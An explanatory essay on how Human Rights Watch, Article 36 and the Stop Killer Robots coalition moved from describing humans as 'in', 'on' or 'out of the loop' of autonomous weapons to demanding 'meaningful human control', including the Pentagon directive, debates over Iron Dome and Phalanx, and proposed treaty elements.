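# How Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots moved from "human in the loop" to "meaningful human control"

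## What did "Losing Humanity" mean by a human in, on or out of the loop?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the early 2010s, governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued over how much of that work a machine may do. Opponents of these weapons at first described the human's role as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Within a few years they wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

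The loop terms entered the campaign through *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch wrote with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School (IHRC) and published in November 2012. The report called for a ban on autonomous weapons, as others had before it. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, listed these forerunners on the blog Duck of Minerva the day the report came out. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and the British organisation Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. But Carpenter also thought that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross best explained why some weapons campaigns become prominent and others stay marginal.

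Seven non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, had already met in New York in October 2012. In April 2013 they and their first allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. According to the campaign's *Our first year of campaigning*, it had 48 member organisations in 23 countries by the end of 2013.

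The coalition focused mainly on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states had already banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in war. In November 2013, its 117 member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* dates the meeting to May 2014. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state's objection could have blocked the meeting.

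### Three categories and a ban

Human Rights Watch and IHRC sorted robotic weapons by what a person contributes to two acts, selecting a target and delivering force:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can do these things "only with a human command".
- With a human on the loop, the weapon does them itself while an operator oversees it and can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, it does them "without any human input or interaction".

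A Predator drone is a human-in-the-loop weapon because its pilot, who may be on the other side of the globe, decides whether to fire.

The two organisations wanted states to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". No such weapon existed yet, they wrote, though some experts expected one within 20 to 30 years. They therefore called for a pre-emptive ban, with a treaty against development, production and use, national laws to the same effect, and early reviews of any technology that might lead to such weapons. They argued that a machine could not follow the laws of war because it could not understand people's intentions, which it would need to do to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. They also argued that a machine would have no compassion to restrain it, and that it was unclear who could fairly be held responsible for any crimes that resulted.

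The phrase "human control" was in use from the start. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, called human control of robotic warfare "essential to minimizing civilian deaths and injuries", in a statement that Carpenter quoted on Duck of Minerva. A reader commented on the post that the argument did not make clear at what level anyone had to exert that control. The three categories seem to address that question but answer it only partly.

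### Where the terms came from

Human Rights Watch and IHRC did not present the categories as their own. Robotic weapons, they wrote, "are often divided" this way.

The image of a loop comes from engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) identifies what may be one of its earliest appearances, in a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues. A sensor passes information to a controller, which sends instructions to a motor, and the circuit closes without anyone's help. If the circuit is extended to an operator who can monitor or reprogram the machine, that person is literally in the loop. Researchers on automation in the 1990s also wrote about "out-of-the-loop" performance, by which, as Wilson and colleagues read them, they mostly meant that an operator had lost track of what the machine was doing. The 2012 definitions cover only control, as Sheridan's loop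 does, and not the operator's information. They distinguish weapons by whether a person can command or override them, without considering whether that person knows enough to do it well.

In the body of the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) and IHRC quoted an earlier use of the loop image in the US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft through 2047. The plan used the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of decision-making. The planners expected technology to cut the time for one circuit to microseconds or nanoseconds. Humans would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would watch machines carry out some of the decisions. The US Air Force also wanted those monitors to be able to override a system instantaneously, which would be difficult if a circuit took only nanoseconds. It left the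 question of whether machines should make lethal decisions to political and military leaders.

So the campaigners inherited the categories as successive stages as well as a classification. Human Rights Watch and IHRC turned the Air Force's sequence into a warning that humans could "start to fade out of the decision-making loop".

It is harder to establish whether their report popularised the terms. Carpenter immediately credited it with clearly distinguishing the three classes, after a period in which people had conflated autonomous weapons with drones. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) repeats the definitions almost word for word, but presents them as terms of "academic literature". The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) still uses the three classes, though it counts as "out of the loop" some defensive systems that Human Rights Watch had excluded from the ban. This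 is fair evidence that the report's wording spread, but it doesn't show that the report made the terms popular, since the Air Force was using two of them three years earlier. In Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a briefing paper from April 2013, the two organisations themselves placed their usage alongside that of "many other sources".

### Supervision too limited to count

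The definitions distinguish a human on the loop from a human out of the loop by whether an operator can override the weapon. Human Rights Watch and IHRC then blurred this distinction by using "fully autonomous weapon" to cover both any weapon with the human out of the loop and any weapon with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapon is "effectively" out of the loop.

In a footnote, "Losing Humanity" cites Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured "lethal autonomous robots" but thought they should have some form of human override. He wrote that such oversight would not be effective if the operator "were merely a rubber stamp". But the report sets no threshold for effective oversight, such as a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per operator. Its examples suggest why someone might criticise the loop terms themselves, as Article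 36 soon did.

The Phalanx, a defensive gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, senses approaching missiles or aircraft and fires at them. The Navy described it as capable of "autonomously performing its own search, detect, evaluation, track ...". The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar System (C-RAM) is its land version, which the US Army sent to bases in Iraq in 2005. An Army publication said that a human operator certifies each target. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch and IHRC quoted, described weaker human control. He said the operator has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom challenge "the better judgment of the machine". C-RAM therefore has a human in the loop by the Army's account, but barely has one on the loop by Singer's.

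Singer's remark about judgment points to automation bias, a problem that more time would not necessarily fix. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is unreliable, or wrong in the case at hand. An operator who has watched a system get a hundred interceptions right has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and half a second is not long enough to check. Hardly anyone uses the override, even though the rules and the system both allow it.

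Israel's Iron Dome shows a different weakness in the definitions. Its radar detects an incoming rocket, and within a split second the system sends an operator a recommended response. The operator must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. Because the missile needs that command, the definitions class Iron Dome as having a human in the loop, the most reassuring of the three classes. Yet this operator may have no more chance to think than the one at C-RAM. The rule about limited supervision doesn't apply, since Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote it for weapons with a human *on* the loop. The footnote supporting that rule describes Thurnher's rubber stamp, but this is someone who *approves* an attack, so the rule doesn't cover that failure.

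Germany developed the Mantis to protect bases in Afghanistan. It can fire six automatic guns within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, in a process that the operator "only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch and IHRC could not tell from their sources whether monitoring included the power to override, which would put the human on the loop rather than out of it.

The South Korean SGR-1 is the most troubling of these cases because its targets are people. South Korea installed these stationary sentry robots along the border with North Korea for testing in 2010, at $200,000 each. Heat and motion sensors detect a person up to two miles away by day. Soldiers in a command centre can then speak to that person and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. At the time, the robot could not fire without a human command, so it had a human in the loop.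 But the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that it also had an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision". If that is right, changing a setting takes the human out of the loop. The weapon's category then depends on how an army is using it, and an inspector could not determine that from the hardware.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC treated the SGR-1 as a "precursor" to fully autonomous weapons. For the defensive guns and missiles, they also used robotics professor Noel Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. An *automatic* robot carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car. An *autonomous* robot works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. They wrote that Phalanx, C-RAM, Iron Dome and Mantis were better classed as automatic,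 though such systems "warrant further study".

### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after the report, the US Department of Defense published its own scheme in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09. It was the first public policy on these weapons from any country. In their review the following April, Human Rights Watch and IHRC matched the directive's terms to those in their report, but the terms correspond less closely than they first appear to.

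| Loop term | Pentagon term | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The Pentagon includes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch |
| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | The Pentagon requires that operators be able to stop an attack before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | The Pentagon's term also covers supervised systems |

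"Losing Humanity" (2012) defines a human as on the loop if they have any power to override the weapon. The Department of Defense's definition also requires that they be able to use that power in time to matter. It therefore includes part of what "Losing Humanity" left to its rule on limited supervision.

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch and IHRC welcomed the mention of judgment but objected to "appropriate", asking whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet that standard. They conceded that a concrete definition was difficult at this stage, but said the Pentagon would have to produce one if it pursued greater autonomy. Their question about the operator was a good one, and it applied equally to their own phrase "so limited".

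The directive also has lighter rules for supervised systems. These weapons may select and engage targets, though not people, to defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Human Rights Watch and IHRC accepted this, comparing these systems to the Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome. They called them automatic and did not envision the ban covering them.

That exemption is hard to reconcile with the 2012 rule. If Singer was right about C-RAM, its human supervision is minimal, and the rule should count it as a fully autonomous weapon. The exemption and the rule are consistent if one first asks whether a machine is autonomous or merely automatic, and considers supervision only if it is autonomous. But the exemption then depends heavily on Sharkey's distinction. A paint robot repeats fixed movements on a car in a known position, whereas a Phalanx has to find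 and follow a missile that someone else has launched. Later models also defend against small gunboats and helicopters, which usually have people in them.

In 2012 the campaigners had given a better reason for leniency toward systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. They said these systems seem less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary and defensive and mostly shoot at munitions, though shrapnel from a successful interception can still kill people in a populated area. That reason depends on a weapon's targets and location, which the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop don't describe, and the campaigners' later treaty proposal had to address these systems again.

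In the review, Human Rights Watch and IHRC also misread the directive, writing that it recognises a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. Human Rights Watch repeated in the accompanying news release that the directive requires this "for now". The directive contains no such requirement, and the word "loop" does not appear in it. Its default rules come close to requiring a human in the loop when people are the targets, since only semi-autonomous weapons may be used against them without special approval. But supervised systems may attack other targets with a human on the loop, and two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can approve weapons outside the default rules. The review itself describes both exceptions.

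Others read the directive very differently at the time. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a post for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, saw it as a "stony rejection" of a ban and a presumption that the United States would go ahead. Human Rights Watch and IHRC called it "in effect a moratorium", with waivers. The text gives some support to both readings, because it restricts autonomous weapons by default and sets out a procedure for approving them. By the end of 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more careful, writing that the directive requires a human in the loop "according to some views".

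The mistake persisted after the review, and American officers made it too. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive contains no "human in the loop" requirement and that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. A year earlier, an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements had said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. Allen pointed out that the policy allowed the uses of autonomy the colonel thought it forbade, and exempted them from senior review.

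## Why did the campaigners turn to "meaningful human control"?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, which used it in April 2013, the month the coalition began. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, Article 36 responded to Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister who had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it settled little, because the Ministry of Defence had taken a different position in a 2011 doctrine note. The ministry imagined a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It wrote that letting the drone fire without approval would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system assessed the laws of war properly.

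Both statements can be true if "human control" is defined loosely enough. Article 36 pointed out that somebody sets some parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It therefore asked for *meaningful* control and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Of these requirements, the 2012 definition of a human in the loop covers only the positive action.

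Article 36 wanted this control over "individual attacks". One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. This was partly because of the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ministry had called such rules difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected that they have no solution in that sense, because the law doesn't set the point at which harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement each time.

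Human Rights Watch and IHRC had asked for a ban on a kind of weapon. Article 36 wanted the ban too, but as part of a wider positive legal obligation to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control. Boillot (2014), speaking for Article 36 at the first CCW meeting of experts, said in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* that by creating this obligation, a treaty would prohibit weapons that operate without the necessary control.

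The British government replied that existing law was enough. Article 36 answered that if Britain believed the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty making that explicit, and that otherwise there was a gap in the law, which a treaty should fill.

### The fire button and the school bus

In November 2013, Article 36 turned this into a direct criticism of the loop terms in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for the CCW delegates who were about to decide whether to discuss these weapons. The memorandum starts by observing that no state is likely to defend a weapon under no human control, such as one that roams at will and kills people without reporting back. If everyone accepts that some human involvement is needed, the dispute has to be about what kind.

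Article 36 wrote that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not settle this. For example, a person might press a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person's command, so by the 2012 definitions it has a human in the loop. But the person has no basis for refusing, so whatever turns on the light in effect chooses the target. The 2012 rule on limited supervision does not cover this case, just as it did not cover Iron Dome.

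Article 36 also looked at an existing weapon, the sensor-fused munition, using two artillery shells as examples, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS-155. Shortly before launch, a commander decides where the munition will search. Its sensors then look for an object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first match. After launch, the commander has no say in which object it strikes.

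Heat is only a proxy for what the commander wants to hit. A tractor, lorry or school bus also has a warm engine and might fit the profile. A better sensor could perhaps tell a bus from a tank, but Article 36 argued that an object's physical characteristics cannot establish whether an attack on it is legal, because the same object can be a lawful target at one time and place and a protected civilian object at another.

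The commander does control the context. If the search area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there, and so to apply the law. Someone who sends a shell over one field for a few seconds can find out whether a school bus is crossing it, but nobody could do that for a whole district over several hours. Article 36 worried that armies would use claims about better sensors to justify searching ever larger areas for longer.

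Together, the two examples show that the loop terms can both overstate and understate human control, which is a stronger objection than Article 36 spelled out. The person at the fire button is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The sensor-fused munition selects and strikes its target with nobody able to override it, so the human is out of the loop, but the commander still has some real control by choosing the area and time.

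The munition is also awkward for Article 36. In April the group had said that operators need to know why a system has suggested a specific object as a target, but a commander who has fired one of these shells cannot know that. Either the requirement was too strict or armies already had a weapon without meaningful human control. Article 36 did not say which. It asked states to explain how they kept control over such weapons, and said that states that could not explain this had no basis for judging future ones.

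### Control over what?

By 2014 people were repeating Article 36's phrase without the words "over individual attacks". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed that the shortened phrase didn't specify what humans had to control. Its paper *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which credits Article 36 with coining the term, offers three possibilities: the weapon system, each individual attack, or the system's "critical functions", which the Red Cross described as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

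Whether a sensor-fused munition counts as under human control depends on what the human must control. An army that has tested the shell and knows how it behaves could say that it controls the *weapon*. It does not control the critical function of selecting a target, because the sensor does that. Whether it controls the *attack* depends on the size of the area, the length of the search and what the commander knows about both.

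UNIDIR thought Article 36's version of meaningful human control was more precise than a human "in" or "on" the loop. The phrase draws attention to the quality of control and gives people responsibility for each attack. But UNIDIR also called "meaningful" inherently subjective. It expected some to argue that a reliable, well-designed system is under sufficient human control even with nobody in the loop for each decision. It cited Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, who had observed that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 meeting. UNIDIR did not think vagueness disqualified the phrase, since the laws of war already use undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Another advantage was that diplomats could discuss the phrase without much technical knowledge.

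### When Human Rights Watch changed its definition

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as able to select and engage targets "without human intervention". In a news release for "Losing Humanity", Human Rights Watch (2012) and IHRC already called the effectiveness of human oversight "questionable", but this doubt was not part of the basic definition. The wording then changed as follows:

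- In November 2013, Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) has "without meaningful human intervention".
- In May 2014, the report "Shaking the Foundations" by Human Rights Watch and IHRC repeats this phrase, while Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) has "without meaningful human involvement".
- In April 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), again written with IHRC, has "without meaningful human control".
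- In April 2016, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* keeps that wording and makes the concept its subject.

"Meaningful" entered the definition by November 2013, and "control" replaced "intervention" between May 2014 and April 2015. Much like the 2012 rule on limited supervision, the adjective excluded human involvement that was only nominal. It also left open what involvement would qualify, and Human Rights Watch and IHRC said in 2013 that treaty drafters would have to consider what counts as human intervention. "Intervention" suggests something a person does while the weapon is operating, whereas a commander can exercise control beforehand by limiting where and for how long a weapon searches. Human Rights Watch did not draw this distinction, however, and may have treated the words as synonyms.

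Human Rights Watch (2013) had used the full phrase before putting it into a definition. On 14 November 2013, it called for "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" in a statement to the CCW meeting for which Article 36 had written its memorandum. But the vocabulary was not yet settled. In a news release a day earlier, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) was still using "without human intervention". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, spoke straight after Human Rights Watch and objected to weapons that operate "without human supervision".

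The new phrase did not replace the old categories at once. Human Rights Watch and IHRC repeated all three loop definitions in the 2013 memorandum and again in a footnote to the 2015 report. But by 2015 they seem to have expected more from a human on the loop than the power to override a weapon. Their example was an operator with oversight, effective review and a veto over the robot's specific targets and strikes.

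### The case for control in 2016

The April 2016 memorandum, also for CCW delegates, is the fullest statement of the new position. Human Rights Watch and IHRC defined meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets. They quoted Article 36's explanation that such control covers when, where and how people use weapons, against what or whom, and with what effects. They also followed Article 36 in requiring control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". They thus answered UNIDIR's question about what humans must control. They did not say how much control is enough, and acknowledged that states would have to agree on a clear definition for the standard to be useful.

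The campaigners gave three reasons for requiring meaningful human control, one of which was dignity. They argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or feel the weight of taking one, so letting it decide who dies would degrade the people it kills. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also added to their earlier point about compassion, saying that people have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation.

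Another reason is compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch and IHRC still doubted that machines could read people's intentions, and wrote that meaningful human control "guarantees" that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force. That may be so, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgement will be good. The legal argument also depends on what machines cannot do, so unlike the argument from dignity, it would lose force if machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians.

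The last reason is accountability. If a robot attacks civilians unexpectedly, a court cannot usefully punish the robot, and a commander who neither intended the attack nor could have prevented it may escape liability. A commander with meaningful control would choose when the weapon fires, so they could be held directly liable. A treaty could also make it a crime to use a weapon without such control, whether or not anything went wrong.

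Human Rights Watch and IHRC directed these arguments at machines that decide alone, but the arguments apply equally when a person only presses the fire button. That person does not deliberate about taking a life or judge whether a target is lawful, and it would be unfair to punish them for something they could not have known. If these are the reasons for wanting a human involved, a human in the loop is not enough.

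### Do the precedents fit machines?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC conceded that no arms treaty had used the term "meaningful human control", but argued that the idea was familiar in law. Their closest precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Under the treaty, a soldier can fire a Claymore mine on command but cannot rig the same mine with a tripwire. This shows that states can draw a legal line based on whether a person decides to fire.

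But a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, while the designers of an autonomous weapon would at least try to make it distinguish between targets. Human Rights Watch and IHRC themselves described mines as uncontrollable "and thus indiscriminate". Defenders of autonomous weapons could accept the ban on mines and reply that a machine able to discriminate is not indiscriminate just because it is uncontrollable. The treaty's distinction between a command and a tripwire is also close to the old one between a human in the loop and out of it, and it offers little help in deciding when a command is meaningful.

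The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines comes nearer to Article 36's approach. It allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control of them. It thus accepted a period without control but limited its length. This makes it a good precedent for time limits but a weaker one for an outright ban.

Biological and chemical weapons are a weaker comparison. A commander chooses when and where to release a gas or a germ but cannot control where it spreads. In 1969 the UN General Assembly condemned the use of these weapons by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, partly because their effects were often "uncontrollable and unpredictable". A commander loses control of an autonomous weapon earlier, when the machine selects a target, but the machine might then fire a single accurate bullet. Human Rights Watch and IHRC left out this difference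 when they called the effects of both kinds of weapon potentially uncontrolled.

Outside disarmament law, they cited the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua alleged that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and selected their targets. The court found that this involvement did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the court added that a state must have effective control over each operation in which violations occurred, not just over the group's actions in general. This requirement resembles the idea of meaningful human control over "individual attacks".

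The court, though, used the test for a different purpose, which was to decide when a state must answer for people outside its own forces. An army's robot belongs to the army, and a year earlier Human Rights Watch and IHRC had written in "Mind the Gap" that responsibility for its unlawful acts could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state using it. Also, under the effective-control test, a state that lacks control is excused, while the campaigners wanted to make the lack of control illegal.

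Command responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Under this doctrine, a commander is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under his or her effective control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC had given four reasons in 2015 why the doctrine would not work for robots:

- A robot has no criminal intent, so there is no underlying crime.
- The commander may not have enough warning of what the robot will do.
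- The commander cannot punish a robot and may be unable to stop it in time.
- The commander may therefore lack effective control over it.

In 2016 they borrowed the doctrine's idea of control as a real ability to prevent harm, but did not propose applying the doctrine itself. This is consistent with the earlier report. It is also a modest use of the precedent, because their solution to the accountability gap relied on making commanders *directly* liable.

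Environmental law is the only one of these precedents that makes control a positive obligation. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, requires states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution. This supports the form of Article 36's proposal. But controlling pollution means monitoring and limiting it through laws and inspections, which can leave some pollution in place. It doesn't require anyone to make a considered decision about each discharge, as the campaigners wanted a person to do for each attack.

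### A reason the campaigners did not give

Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued at length for human control, but neither their memorandums of November 2013 and April 2016 nor "Shaking the Foundations" and "Mind the Gap" explain why they moved away from the loop terms, so their reasons have to be inferred. The 2016 memorandum even uses "a human in the loop" once without comment.

Article 36's argument is the most likely influence. Article 36 had coined the phrase and helped to found the coalition, and Human Rights Watch was using the group's words by the meeting where it criticised the loop terms. The 2016 memorandum quotes Article 36's definition. The idea also suited Human Rights Watch's rule on limited supervision.

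Diplomacy probably mattered too, though more as a reason to keep the phrase than to adopt it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts and at least 27 that did so in 2015. These figures include any state that mentioned human control, even Israel, which had called a requirement of meaningful human control unnecessary. But across the two meetings, at least a dozen states said human control was necessary, and Denmark wanted "all use of force" to remain under meaningful human control.

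By November 2015, only nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC listed just two of them, Ecuador and the Holy See, among the states that had mentioned human control, though their list covers only statements posted on the UN's website and may miss some. The list also included states such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which were not listed as calling for a ban. This wider use of the language of control may well explain why the phrase had become part of the definition by April 2015 and had its own memorandum a year later, but it cannot explain why Human Rights Watch took up the phrase in November 2013, six months before the experts first met.

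## What would the proposed treaty require?

The coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, set out its own account of meaningful human control in November 2019, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also teaches at IHRC, prepared it with her law students. Docherty's question-and-answer paper of the same title followed in February 2020. Both papers describe what a treaty should contain and leave the wording to the states that would negotiate it.

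### A duty with a ban inside it

The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, meaning that sensor processing rather than a person determines which object the weapon hits. It would cover the sensor-fused shells that Article 36 discussed and existing missile defences, but not the Predator drone, whose pilot picks the target. The coalition wanted a wide scope so that states would have to assess all such systems and no troubling one would be left out. Coverage would no longer depend, as it had in 2012, on whether a machine is "automatic" or "autonomous".

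A weapon within the scope is not necessarily illegal. The treaty would place three kinds of obligation on states:

- a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force
- prohibitions on weapons that are unacceptable by design
- positive obligations to use all other sensor-based weapons only under meaningful human control

The general duty concerns what armies and police forces do, whatever machines they use. Docherty favored a general rule because nobody can foresee all the technology and because it would close loopholes in the specific rules. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with IHRC, adds that the duty would cover algorithms used anywhere in the targeting process. Suppose that software picks out a house from surveillance data and a pilot bombs it on the software's recommendation. The 2012 demand would not have covered this case,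 because the bomb does not select the target and the pilot is in the loop, but the state might still breach the general duty if nobody was able to question the recommendation.

The prohibitions cover the development, production and use of weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The coalition's examples are systems too complex for their users to understand, perhaps because of machine learning, and systems that can change critical settings without human authorisation. Docherty wrote that the ban would stop research only if the technology had no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or if its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons.

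The positive obligations cover weapons that are acceptable only in some uses. A treaty could require operators to understand a weapon before activating it, set minimum reliability standards, or limit where and how long the weapon operates. An army that ignored these limits would be breaking the law by using a permitted weapon as a fully autonomous one.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC found a model for this structure in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians. Under one article, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. Later articles ban indiscriminate attacks and require precautions, such as verifying targets and giving warnings where possible.

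The ban that Human Rights Watch and IHRC demanded in 2012 had thus become one way of carrying out a wider duty, much as Article 36 had proposed. The duty would amount to a ban if no autonomous weapon could meet the standard of meaningful human control, but under the 2019 proposal, some sensor-based weapons are expected to meet it. The difference between the duty and a ban may have seemed small at first. The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), at a Washington research institute, observed that many supporters of a ban wanted to require meaningful human control over all weapons because they thought autonomous ones were unlikely to meet that standard.

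Docherty anticipated the objection that the positive obligations would weaken the ban. She replied that they create no exceptions to it and regulate only weapons it doesn't cover. That is true, but the number of weapons the ban covers now depends on what counts as control.

### What control consists of

The coalition drew on statements by states and experts to divide meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components.

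| Kind | Component | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Understanding the surroundings | The operator knows who and what is in the area |
| Decision-making | Understanding the weapon | The operator knows what it might identify as a target |
| Decision-making | Time to deliberate | The operator can weigh the legal rules, such as proportionality |
| Technological | Predictability and reliability | The weapon behaves as people expect, and does so consistently |
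| Technological | Relaying information | The operator can notice that the situation has changed |
| Technological | Ability to intervene after activation | The operator can stop or redirect an attack if civilians arrive or soldiers surrender |
| Operational | Limit on the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force | The assessment does not go out of date |
| Operational | Limit on how long the weapon operates | Less can change while it is active |
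| Operational | Limit on the size and nature of the area | The weapon meets fewer surprises |
| Operational | Limit on types of target | The weapon may, for example, attack equipment but not people |

The coalition wrote that the components "often work in tandem". An override is of little use to an operator who lacks information or the time to think about it. Tight limits on area and duration can make an override less important, because a commander who has checked a field can expect little to change there within a few seconds.

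In 2012, a human was "on the loop" if they could override the weapon. That power is now one of ten entries in the table. The table has no entry for the human command that put someone "in the loop", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A sensor-fused shell that searches a small area for a few seconds could therefore meet the requirements with the human out of the loop. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on would not meet them, because that person has no understanding of the target. Docherty also ruled out control that consists only of switching a weapon on.

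### Iron Dome and Phalanx under both schemes

Under the 2012 definitions, Iron Dome has a human in the loop and Phalanx has at best a human on the loop. But Human Rights Watch and IHRC exempted both systems from the ban because they considered them automatic.

The proposed treaty would cover both systems because their sensors find the targets. The next question is whether they are unacceptable by design and, if not, whether armies use them with enough control. Docherty noted that they work within "tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", target munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. She concluded that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" and that the final treaty was unlikely to restrict them.

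This explanation is better than the one from 2012 because it covers what the weapons shoot at and where, which the loop terms left out. But it does not address the decision-making components. An operator who must respond within a split second has hardly any time to deliberate, and Docherty did not explain why the other components make up for this.

Bode and Watts (2021) disputed her conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and concluded that human control over specific targeting decisions had in some situations become meaningless. In automatic mode, five short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Bode and Watts doubted that anyone could deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in that time. They also argued that at this speed, a requirement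 for human approval can in practice become only a brief chance to object. That would apply to Iron Dome's operator as well as to someone supervising a Phalanx.

They supported their case with accidents, including the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missiles in 2003. These accidents involved systems other than Iron Dome, and the victims were in aircraft. A system that fires only at incoming rockets has fewer opportunities to shoot down an aircraft by mistake. The accidents are therefore good evidence that an operator with an override may not have meaningful control, but weaker evidence that Iron Dome is dangerous.

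Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, opposed a single standard for all autonomous weapons and thought milder human control might be enough for certain defensive systems. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that human control is sometimes impossible or an illusion. For example, ship self-defence systems engage targets at superhuman speed and may work less well with a human in the loop. If that is right, Phalanx is acceptable mostly because of its targets and location, rather than because of human control.

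### Why ban weapons that target people?

The coalition also proposed a ban on all systems that select and engage people, even those under meaningful human control. These systems have to represent people as data, such as their weight, heat or sound. The coalition argued that killing someone because they match such a profile violates human dignity. It also warned that the profiles could single out people by age, gender or other social identities, whether or not anyone intended this.

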